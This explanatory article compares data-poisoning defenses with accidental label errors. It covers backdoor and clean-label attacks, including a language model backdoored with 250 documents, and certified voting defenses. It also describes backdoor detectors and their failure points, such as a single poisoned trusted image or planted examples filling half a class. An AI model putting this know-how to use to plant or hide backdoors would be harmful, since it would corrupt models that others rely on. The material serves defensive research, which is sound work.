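# Do defenses against deliberate data tampering also catch accidental corruption of training data?

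## The two kinds of corruption and how a detector is scored

Machine-learning models learn from training data, a large collection of examples. Each example usually pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give. The label for an animal photograph might be "cat", and the label for an email in a spam filter's data is "spam" or "not spam". Language models mostly don't need people to write labels, because the next word in a passage can serve as the label for the words before it. Chatbot developers add a stage in which people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the label is the person's choice.

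Training pulls a model's outputs toward the labels whether or not the labels are right, so bad examples can do damage. They get into a dataset in two ways. In data poisoning, somebody deliberately changes or adds training examples to alter what the trained model does. Accidental corruption covers unintended faults, such as wrong labels, slanted human judgments, badly collected text, or machine-written text mistaken for human writing.

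Security researchers study deliberate tampering and data-quality researchers study accidental corruption, mostly separately. Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021) surveyed both fields in *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*. They identify malicious intent as the difference and describe defense against poisoning as an extreme version of data cleaning. If intent is the only difference, a tool built to catch one kind of corruption should catch the other reasonably well. Researchers often don't test this. For example, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) tested ten detectors of wrong labels on 19 datasets in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, but left poisoning attacks out of scope.

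### What attackers plant

The simplest attack is label flipping, in which the attacker leaves the input alone and changes its label, for example by marking phishing emails "not spam". The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that an attacker may need to flip the labels on a large percentage of the data to severely reduce a model's overall accuracy.

A backdoor is narrower because the planted behavior appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choosing. The resulting classifier put any picture with the patch into that class. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase.

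In clean-label poisoning, every planted example has a label that looks correct. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) requires that the label look correct to a person who inspects it. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a program file to a threat-intelligence service, and antivirus software then labels it, so an attacker controls the file's contents but not its label. The categories overlap, since a backdoor can also be clean-label. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) therefore sorts attacks by whether the attacker changed the label, the input, or both.

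### What goes wrong by itself

Most people first picture accidental corruption as random mislabeling, such as a tired annotator labeling a photograph of a cat "dog". Truly random errors are rarer than the name suggests, because people confuse things that look alike. A tiger is more likely to be mislabeled as a cheetah than as a CD player.

Labeler bias is a consistent tilt in human judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a person who rewards a confident reply even when the answer is wrong. Task design can also cause the tilt. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to name objects in photographs, with and without a suggested answer. For kitchen objects in COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the suggestion raised the probability of the suggested class by 16.8 percentage points. It had no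 such effect for street scenes in the driving dataset KITTI.

A scraping artifact is a fault that automatic collection introduces into the data. A program may read a two-column page straight across and join halves of unrelated sentences. When image collectors use the search query as the label, every wrong result from the search engine becomes a mislabeled image.

Synthetic contamination is model-generated content that enters training data unrecognized or unchecked. Suppose chatbot-written product reviews fill a shop's website, and a crawler collects them as customers' opinions. There may be no wrong label to find, because the label is the next word on the page, and that word is recorded correctly.

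### Intent is not in the data

An inattentive annotator and a spammer with access to the database can both produce the same row: a spam email labeled "not spam". A program can't tell from that row which of them did it, but it can use the traces that deliberate tampering tends to leave, such as a repeated pattern or a run of errors that all favor one outcome.

Such traces also occur without an attack. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If one photographer supplies most of the horse pictures in a dataset and stamps a logo on each, the logo works as a trigger for "horse". A detector that flags the logo has arguably done its job, even though nobody meant any harm.

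The table compares the two kinds of corruption on the five properties that matter most for detection. It gives the usual case for each kind, and most entries have exceptions.

| Kind | Share of the data | Do the faults resemble one another? | Hidden on purpose? | Does ordinary testing reveal the damage? | Can one get a trusted set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Large for broad damage, small for one target | Often | Sometimes | Yes if broad | Yes, people can check labels |
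| Backdoor | Often tiny | Yes, through the trigger | Yes | No | Yes, if no trigger slips in |
| Clean-label poisoning | Often tiny | Often, but not visibly | Yes | Rarely | Hard, since examples look fine |
| Random mislabeling | Often several percent | No | No | Partly | Yes, at the cost of relabeling |
| Labeler bias | Potentially every judgment | Yes, they lean one way | No | Not if the same people labeled the test data | Hard, since checkers may share the bias |
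| Scraping artifacts | Varies by source | Yes, within one source or tool | No | Rarely | Yes, by reading a sample |
| Synthetic contamination | Usually unknown | Loosely | Not from the model's developer | Rarely | Yes, from text older than chatbots |

### How much real data is wrong

The best-known figures for label errors come from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They ran an automatic detector over ten popular datasets of images, text and audio, then showed flagged examples to five paid workers each. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the given label. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. This is a lower bound because nobody checked the examples that the detector didn't flag. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 5.83% for the ImageNet validation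 set (photographs) and about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches). Whang and colleagues cite rates of 8% to 38% for several other real-world datasets.

Newer audits mostly find more errors, partly because they look for more kinds of error. Penquitt and colleagues had people re-annotate four object-detection datasets, in which each label gives a box around an object and the object's class. Wrong classes were uncommon, at roughly 1% to 4%, but the original annotators had left out 11% of the objects in Cityscapes, 13% in COCO, 19% in Pascal VOC and 42% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes regions that the dataset's makers had chosen to ignore, and many of the missing objects are small. Counting only confident cases at least 40 pixels high reduced the number of missing boxes in COCO from 16,219 to 2,685.

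In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and their colleagues (2026) audited two tests in which a model turns a question into a database query. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one test and in 62.8% of the 121 examples they could check in the other. Both figures count ambiguous questions as errors, which is fair for a test but makes them hard to compare with a wrong-label rate.

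With human preferences, it is unclear what counts as an error, since two reasonable people may disagree about which reply is better. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise at 1.44% in one public preference dataset and 47.77% in another. For a third, HH-RLHF, it estimates 39%, while in *RLTHF* (2025) 25% of that dataset's labels differed from the model's. The gap between the two HH-RLHF figures suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method.

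### What the five properties do to a detector

Accidental label errors often make up several percent of a dataset, but planted examples can be far scarcer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) backdoored a language model with 250 documents, or 0.00016% of its training text. Methods that look for a suspicious group of examples work less well when there are so few. NIST observes that filtering the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it and worse against stealthy attacks.

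Backdoored images share a trigger, which clustering methods can look for. Scattered random errors have no shared feature, but each one conflicts with its correctly labeled neighbors, and a detector can use that conflict instead. Systematic accidental errors are harder to detect. If annotators nearly always label one sort of wolf a husky, the wrong labels form a pattern that a model can learn like any other, and they no longer conflict with their neighbors.

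The two kinds of corruption differ most in concealment, and Zeng and colleagues measured how it affects human checkers. They made 16 poisoned sets of 1,000 small photographs, each with 10% bad examples, and gave them to 48 professional data labelers. The labelers caught 91.67% of the examples in which only the label was wrong and about 89% of those in which the attacker had altered both image and label. When the attacker had altered only the image, they caught less than 14%, barely better than guessing, which would catch 10%. They also rejected about 9% of the clean pictures. Human review is therefore a decent defense against ordinary mistakes but a poor one against an attacker who leaves the labels alone.

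Ordinary testing means scoring the trained model on examples that the developer held back. It exposes an attack that degrades performance overall but can miss a backdoor, because the held-back examples do not contain the trigger. It may also miss accidental corruption, because the test data usually came through the same process as the training data and has the same faults. One object detector trained on KITTI's original annotations scored 78.5 on those annotations and 27.3 on the re-annotated version by Penquitt and colleagues. Some of that drop reflects a change in what counts as an object, but a developer who had only the original data would have seen no problem. Northcutt and colleagues found a related effect in image classifiers. On mislabeled test images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often.

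A trusted set, a small collection of examples known to be good, would help with much of this. Many defenses assume one, but that assumption is fragile when there is an adversary. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a backdoor detector with 100 trusted images caught 99.95% of the poisoned examples, but only 3.11% after a single poisoned image got into the trusted set. A method for training on randomly mislabeled data was much less sensitive to errors in its trusted set. With 20 of its 100 trusted examples mislabeled, the accuracy of the model it produced fell from 91% to 82%, still above the 70% from training without any defense. The two methods do different jobs, so the comparison only suggests that a carelessly assembled trusted set may be good enough for accidental corruption even if it is useless against attacks.

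### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each example a suspicion score and flag those above a cutoff the user picks. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) sets out the basic quantities. Recall is the share of bad examples that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of good examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad.

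AUROC and AUPRC measure a detector's performance across all cutoffs, so the user doesn't have to choose one. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUPRC is the average share of flagged examples that are bad as the user loosens the cutoff to catch more of the bad ones. A guessing detector's AUPRC equals the share of bad examples in the data, which is 0.5 if half are bad but only 0.09 if there is one bad example for every ten good ones.

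McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote the two in a form that makes the relation plain. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly drawn bad example, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the share of good examples that score above $t$, $F(t)$ the share of all examples that score above $t$, and $\pi$ the share of bad examples. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right].$$

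$F(t)$ is small near the top of the ranking, so a false alarm there lowers AUPRC much more than one further down. AUROC weights all false alarms equally. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the two measures should depend on how the ranking will be used. They disagree with the many researchers who consider AUPRC the better measure whenever bad examples are rare. AUPRC suits someone who can review only the top of the list. It is less suitable for finding planted examples if the low-ranked ones do the harm.

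Attack success rate measures the trained model rather than the detector. It is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Researchers usually report it alongside the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, which an attacker wants to keep normal. Accidental corruption has no trigger, so studies of it use accuracy or a similar measure, preferably on clean test data.

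### The same detector on common and rare faults

Suppose a dataset has a million examples, and a detector catches 90% of the bad ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the good ones.

If 60,000 of a million labels are wrong, a rate close to ImageNet's, the detector catches 54,000 of them and also flags 9,400 of the 940,000 good examples. About 85% of the flagged examples are bad, so the list is worth reviewing by hand.

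If the only bad examples are 250 planted ones, the detector catches 225 and wrongly flags about 10,000 good examples, so about 2% of the examples it flags are bad. The detector is the same, and its AUROC could be identical in both cases. To get back to 85%, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.004%.

Real audits show the effect, but not consistently. In audits by Northcutt and colleagues, workers confirmed errors in 54 of 275 flagged images in CIFAR-10, a photograph dataset with an error rate of 0.54%, and in 1,870 of 2,500 flagged examples in QuickDraw, where errors are common. But they also confirmed 275 of 307 flags in an audio dataset where only 1.35% of labels were wrong. The difficulty depends on how easy the errors are to spot as well as how rare they are.

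### Catching bad examples and getting a better model

A detector with a 2% hit rate is poor at identifying the attacker's examples, but it may still work as a defense. A developer who throws out everything it flags loses about 1% of the data and leaves 25 planted examples behind. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to install the backdoor, so 25 might well be harmless for that particular attack.

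George and colleagues also filtered datasets with many detectors, trained models on what remained, and found only a mild correlation between a detector's AUROC and the quality of the resulting model. One likely reason is that detectors tended to remove examples from the rarer classes, which look suspicious because they are hard to learn, but whose loss harms the model most. When the researchers tuned the cutoff for removing examples on held-back data with the same label errors, the tuned cutoff mostly removed nothing, and filtering gave no improvement over training on everything. With clean held-back data, filtering usually helped.

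Corrections also don't have to be right every time to be useful. In *RLTHF*, researchers reversed the quarter of human preference labels in HH-RLHF that their model disagreed with. Some of those reversals were presumably wrong, but the model trained on the altered labels improved more than the one trained on the originals.

Researchers commonly test detectors by scrambling some labels at random in a clean dataset, so that they know which examples are bad. This random noise is neither an attack nor a natural accident, and success on it may not carry over to either. George and colleagues compared random label noise with the errors that imperfect labeling rules make on the same datasets, and found no clear correlation between how well a filtering method did on the two. Penquitt and colleagues tested three label-error detectors on the real errors in their four datasets. Two of the detectors had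 earlier done well on artificial errors, but all three did worse than a much simpler method, which takes the objects that a model detects but the annotations lack and ranks them by the model's confidence. On COCO, at its best cutoff, the simple method found 51% of the real errors, and about 62% of its flags were false alarms.

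## What worst-case guarantees promise about accidents

Some defenses come with a mathematical proof that a stated property of the model holds as long as no more than a certain number of training examples are bad, whatever is wrong with those examples. A test on scrambled labels, by contrast, only shows how a method did on those particular labels. The proof doesn't depend on intent, so if it covers every possible way to change 70 examples, it also covers 70 that an annotator mislabeled by accident.

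Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, had accidents in mind when they analyzed an adversary with unlimited computing power. Their examples of error sources are an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable communication equipment. They reasoned that real faults can corrupt data unpredictably, so it is safer to assume nothing about the form of the errors.

A worst-case guarantee against tampering also applies to accidents, but only if they are no larger than the proof allows and are the kind of change it covers. Accidental corruption in real datasets often exceeds the allowed size.

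### Four models of bad data

In the standard theoretical setting, a learner sees random examples labeled by an unknown rule and has to come up with a rule that is nearly right. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official learning to spot smugglers, who wants to be 98% sure of ending up with a rule that works at least 80% of the time. Theorists have studied several ways for a share $\eta$ of the examples to go bad:

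- In random classification noise, chance flips each label independently with probability $\eta$ and leaves the inputs alone.
- An oblivious adversary acts before anyone draws the sample. It replaces the distribution that examples come from with another one, which may differ from the original by at most $\eta$ in the probability of any event.
- In malicious noise, examples arrive one at a time, and with probability $\eta$ the adversary may replace the next one with anything. It knows the examples so far but not the ones to come.
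- In nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and then chooses which examples to replace, up to a share of about $\eta$.

Random noise is remarkably mild. Angluin and Laird proved that, for a finite set of candidate rules and enough examples, a learner can pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, as long as $\eta$ is below one half. Suppose a rule is wrong on a share $d$ of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round, so its expected rate of disagreement is

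$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$, so it has the lowest rate of disagreement with the labels. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of them, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of inputs disagrees with 42%. That small gap can be detected with a large enough sample, but finding the best rule can still take impractically long.

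Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any set of rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once an adversary controls a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples. For 90% accuracy the limit is about 9%, and neither more data nor more computing time raises it. In their proof, two rules differ only on some rare inputs, and the adversary uses its examples to make the data look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess. A developer who knows that the errors are random can tolerate far more of them than this worst-case limit allows.

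### Whether it matters that the adversary sees the data

An annotator who mislabels one photograph in a dataset of 50,000 usually hasn't looked at the others, but an attacker may have downloaded the whole dataset. If seeing the rest of the data made attackers much stronger, a defense proven against oblivious corruption, which is chosen without seeing that data, would give little protection against them.

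Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that the knowledge helps surprisingly little if the defender can collect more data. Take any algorithm that works on $n$ examples against an oblivious adversary. Collect a larger sample of size

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right),$$

let an adversary who sees all of it make the same kind of change at the same rate, and run the algorithm on $n$ examples picked at random from the result. Here $d$ is the number of things the adversary can turn one example into. The adversary's best chance of causing any given outcome then differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two settings.

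Blanc and Valiant give the example of a fair coin and an adversary who may change half of the tosses. The adversary sees the tosses and turns over whichever side came up less often, so the learner gets all heads half of the time and all tails the other half. No single biased coin would produce these results. But an oblivious adversary could produce them by first choosing at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, and one of those two coins must do at least as much damage as the random choice on average. Blanc and Valiant show that, after the random picking, every attack by an adversary who sees the data comes close to a random choice among oblivious attacks.

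The guarantee can require a lot of extra data. For $n = 1{,}000$, the bound exceeds a trillion examples, ignoring constants. Some increase is unavoidable for certain tasks, but the amount actually needed is often unknown and can be small. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) covers deciding which of two distributions the data came from, a task that needs comparable amounts of data under either adversary after a slight adjustment of the corruption rate.

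The equivalence also doesn't extend to random noise. An oblivious adversary still picks the most damaging distribution within its budget, and random label flips are only one of its options. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an algorithm known only to handle random flips.

The kind of change can matter more than what the adversary knows. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that a malicious adversary in effect only adds bad examples, while a nasty one also removes good ones. They proved that this makes little difference to fast algorithms that must work for every distribution of inputs. For a fixed distribution, they constructed problems in which fast algorithms tolerate far more malicious noise than nasty noise, by any factor one cares to name. (The proof relies on a standard assumption from cryptography.)

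In those problems, the learner has to recover a secret key from the labels. A malicious adversary can add an example that contradicts a true one, but the learner sees the contradiction and treats that part of the key as unknown. A nasty adversary overwrites the true example, so there is no contradiction to see. The problems are artificial, but ordinary datasets have a similar difference. You can tell that something is wrong when a photograph has two conflicting labels, but not when it has a single wrong one.

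### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed a defense that works with ordinary neural networks and gives a separate guarantee, called a certificate, for each test input. It has three steps:

1. Sort the training examples into $k$ groups with a hash, a fixed calculation on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$.
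2. Train one model on each group, fixing the order of the examples and the random seed so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. Let all the models vote on each new input. The class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the class with the lower number.

An example's group depends on nothing but the example. Adding or deleting one example therefore changes one group and at most one vote. That vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the answer stays the same after any

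$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't.

Suppose 180 of 250 models vote "cat", 40 vote "dog" and 30 vote for various other classes. "Cat" leads "dog" by 140 votes, so 70 insertions or deletions can at worst produce a tie at 110. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the certificate is 70 if that class is "cat" and 69 if it is "dog". A changed label counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a certificate of 70 covers 35 wrong labels.

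The certificate also holds when it is computed from the corrupted dataset, which is the only one the developer has after an accident. If the clean dataset is within $\bar\rho$ changes of it, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but as Elan Rosenfeld says of a related defense in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways".

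*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors if the attack depends on poisoned training data. Voting limits how many votes a few examples can affect, whatever those examples contain. It therefore doesn't have to tell a planted trigger from a natural feature, which nobody can do without further assumptions about the attack.

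Grouping by hash also limits the effect of exact duplicates in scraped data. If a crawler saves the same page a thousand times, all the copies land in one group and affect only one vote. Near-copies, such as the same page with a different date in the footer, would probably scatter across many groups.

### Certified changes and real errors

A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so large certificates need many models, which leaves each model with less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi got 70% accuracy with 50 models. For half of the test images, the answer was correct and certified against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56%, and the number of insertions or deletions certified for half of the images fell to five.

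Results were much better under the assumption that only the labels could be bad. Each model could then learn from all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own group, and a changed label affected only one group. With 1,000 models, each using 50 labels, accuracy was 89%, and the answers for half of the test images were guaranteed to stay correct with up to 392 wrong labels.

The table compares these results with estimates of how many labels are wrong in the same training sets. The first two estimates apply the test-set error rates that Northcutt and colleagues found, which are lower bounds. The third uses a version of CIFAR-10 relabeled by majority vote among three annotators per image. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives that version's error rate as about 9%. The certified numbers hold for at least half of the test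 images, and all come from models trained on the original labels.

| Training set | Estimated wrong labels | Certified wrong labels if the images are trusted | Certified wrong labels if nothing is trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) | 90 | 645 | 254 |
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 270 | 392 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, labeled afresh | 4,500 | 392 | 4 |

The simple argument from attacks to accidents holds by a wide margin for MNIST. For the original CIFAR-10, it holds only if the images are trusted. For the fresh labels, it falls short by more than a factor of ten even in the best case.

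A better way of combining models may not help much. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. Further progress would then have to come mostly from models that need less data. The rise from 4 to 392 on CIFAR-10 came partly from using models that needed only 50 labels each.

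### When the errors outnumber the certificate

If 4,500 wrong labels are spread over 250 groups of 200 images, each group gets about 18. Since every group contains errors, the proof can't rule out that every model's vote has changed. The models may still work well, because the proof allows for a very unlikely accident in which each bad example changes a vote, no two land in the same group, and every changed vote goes to the runner-up.

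Suppose instead that the errors change one vote in five, at random, in the example with 180 votes for "cat" and 40 for "dog". "Cat" loses 36 votes. If these spread evenly over the other nine classes, "dog" gains four of them and loses about eight of its own. "Cat" still wins by more than 100 votes, even though the errors reached all 250 groups.

Another certified defense allows a more direct comparison, because it adds random label errors on purpose. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, flip each training label with probability $q$, train a classifier, and ask which prediction would be most common over all possible random flips. An attacker who changes a few labels beforehand barely alters the mix of randomly flipped datasets, so a prediction with a large enough majority can't lose it. With two classes, and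 a share $p$ of the flipped datasets leading to the winning prediction, the answer is safe against $r$ changed labels if

$$r \le \frac{\ln\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)}.$$

With $q = 0.4$ and $p = 0.99$, that gives 19 labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier on features learned without the labels, so they can calculate a bound on $p$ instead of training thousands of models.

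With $q$ set to 0.12 on CIFAR-10, a typical random draw has about 6,000 wrong labels. The method classified half of the test images correctly with a certificate that an attacker could not change the answer by altering any 175 labels. A certificate that large requires $p$ to be extremely close to 1, so for those images nearly every random set of about 6,000 errors left the answer unchanged, even though the certificate covers only 175 chosen errors.

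Part of that difference could come from a loose proof, but attackers are much more efficient than random corruption at changing a particular prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier trained on 1,800 photographs to distinguish dogs from fish. For more than 99% of the test images, they could change the prediction by flipping at most 23 training labels, chosen for that image. Their defense certified correct answers for 81.3% of the images against the same number of flips. Attackers seem to have less of an advantage when they try to lower a neural network's overall accuracy. Paleka and Sanyal cite work in which, on some datasets, the worst poisoning researchers could devise reduced test accuracy about as much as uniform label noise did.

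This reassurance does not apply to systematic errors, such as the wolves labeled as huskies, because many models will learn the same mistake and switch their votes to the same wrong class. Certificates that depend on counting changed examples are also unlikely to help with labeler bias, since a shared bias can affect every label in the dataset.

### How accidental errors help a later attacker

Label errors can damage a model's robustness to altered inputs as well as its accuracy on ordinary ones. Attackers can leave the training data alone and instead alter the inputs to a finished model, for example by changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The adversarial risk at radius $\rho$ is the share of test inputs that have a wrongly classified point within distance $\rho$.

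Large neural networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on test data. But a model that has memorized a wrong label has a small pocket of wrong answers around that example, and an attacker can push nearby inputs into the pocket. Paleka and Sanyal asked how much worse these pockets get when somebody places them deliberately. They compared a poisoner, who inserts $\eta m$ mislabeled points wherever they do most harm in a training set of size $m$, with uniform noise, which flips each label in a training set of size $T$ with probability $\eta$. They proved that

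$$R^{\text{uniform}}_{2\rho} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, R^{\text{poison}}_{\rho}$$

with high probability, if $T$ is larger than $m$ by roughly a factor of $\log m$. Here $R$ is the adversarial risk.

To see why, suppose we draw a ball of radius $\rho$ around each of the poisoner's points and discard the balls that inputs rarely fall into. We can do this so that the remaining balls still cover at least half of the endangered inputs. With enough random examples, every remaining ball will contain a mislabeled one by chance. Any two points in a ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so the mislabeled example endangers the whole ball at the doubled radius.

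The theorem assumes that the model fits every training label and that the poisoner can place wrong labels but can't plant a trigger. It counts only the risk from mislabeled points, leaving out inputs that are near a boundary between classes anyway. The guarantee also needs many more examples than the factor of $\log m$ alone suggests. If the poisoner has 50,000 examples, a 9% noise rate and a resulting risk of one half, the formal version requires about 2.3 million examples with uniform noise to give the guarantee with 95% probability.

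Such theorems may also explain little about real images. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that a companion theorem on uniform noise would need more than $10^{784}$ training examples to account for an effect that experiments on MNIST had already shown with 50,000. They suspect that the way neural networks fit wrong labels makes the pockets larger than the theory requires.

Human labeling errors made networks less vulnerable to attack than uniform noise did. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on the freshly labeled CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise at the same 9% rate, until they fit every label. The network trained with human errors was almost as hard to attack as one trained on the original labels, while the network trained with uniform errors was clearly easier to attack. Human errors also did less harm than uniform ones on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where about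 40% of the human labels were wrong. This is probably because people mostly mislabel unusual pictures. Few test images resemble those pictures, so an attacker has few inputs to push into the misclassified regions around them.

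## Backdoor detectors that look for unusual examples inside a trained model

Backdoor detectors try to find bad examples, unlike certified defenses, which only limit the harm those examples can do. Most detectors look for traces of the attack inside a model trained on the suspect data.

A neural network that classifies images processes each image in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the last layer's output determines the predicted label. The list from a late layer is the network's representation of the image. Two photographs of a dog from different angles have very different pixels but usually similar representations, because training strengthens whatever helps the network predict the label.

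The trigger in a backdoored dataset makes the tampered examples much easier to detect. Suppose an attacker puts a small patch on 250 photographs of airplanes and labels them "bird". Nothing else in those pictures suggests a bird, so the easiest way for the network to match the labels is to react strongly to the patch. The network then classifies real birds and patched airplanes as birds for different reasons, and their representations may differ enough for a program to tell them apart.

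### Spectral signatures step by step

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) turned this idea into a procedure that needs no trusted set. The user supplies only an upper limit $b$ on the number of planted examples.

1. Train a network on all the data, including any planted examples.
2. Take every example with a given label, such as "bird", and record the representations $r_1, \dots, r_n$.
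3. Subtract the average representation $\bar r$ from each.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the results spread out most (the top singular vector of the matrix they form).
5. Give each example the score $s_i = \left((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\right)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Discard the $1.5b$ examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on what remains.

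The direction of greatest spread can reveal the attack because two separate groups in one class add to the spread along the line between them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the planted share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the average planted and the average clean representation. The covariance matrix, which describes the spread in every direction, is then

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{planted}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

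If each group's variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the first two terms together contribute at most $\sigma^2$. The last term contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along the line between the two averages and nothing at right angles to it. When that contribution is large, $v$ must point roughly along this line, and the planted examples lie far out along it.

Tran and colleagues proved that if $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, there is a cutoff with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the planted ones below it. For the proof to apply, the clean and planted averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of a class is planted, and about 77 if 0.1% is planted. The method can also work at smaller distances.

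On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 planted images to a class of 5,000, using a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. One round of removal usually left at most a few planted images, although in the worst run 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the trigger caused misclassification about as rarely as in a network that had never been trained on it. The same procedure didn't work on raw pixels, so the network's learning has to amplify the signal first.

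The procedure discards images even when there was no attack. With $b = 250$, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these are harmless, and all of them are if there was no attack. Removing them barely reduced overall accuracy in Tran and colleagues' experiments, but the discarded images are the ones furthest out along their class's main axis of variation, not a random sample.

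Tran and colleagues tested whether natural variety would hide an attack by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and planting cars in it. The procedure removed every planted car in all eight runs, so the trigger stood out more than the difference between cats and dogs did. Without the cars, though, the direction of greatest spread might well have been the one separating cats from dogs.

Later tests were less favorable. According to *PiDAn* (2022), discarding the 15% of examples with the highest scores removed less than half of the planted images in an ImageNet experiment and less than 30% in one on traffic signs, and the retrained models remained highly vulnerable. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.934 on CIFAR-10 when 1% of all training images were planted, 0.811 at 5%, and 0.545 at 10%, which is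 close to guessing.

Tamang gives no reason for the collapse, but the scoring formula may explain it. At 10%, planted images made up half of the target class. On average, clean examples lie $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the class average, and planted ones lie $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from it on the other side. When $\varepsilon$ is one half, these distances are equal, and squaring them removes the information about which side an example is on. NIST's observation that filtering works better against larger attacks therefore stops holding for this method once planted examples make up half or more of their class.

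### Clustering, blending and working backward from the model

Activation clustering also uses the representations of one class at a time, but it splits them into two clusters and treats one, usually the smaller, as suspect. It assumes that planted examples form their own group and that a clean class doesn't divide in the same way. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), it was nearly perfect on handwritten digits with 10% planted examples, while clustering the raw images was right only 58.6% of the time. It made no errors on traffic signs or on a text dataset.

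The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so users need a rule for ignoring some splits. Tamang ignored any split in which the smaller cluster held more than 35% of the class. The detector flagged none of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images when half of the target class was planted, probably because of that rule. The attack success rate was 97.2%.

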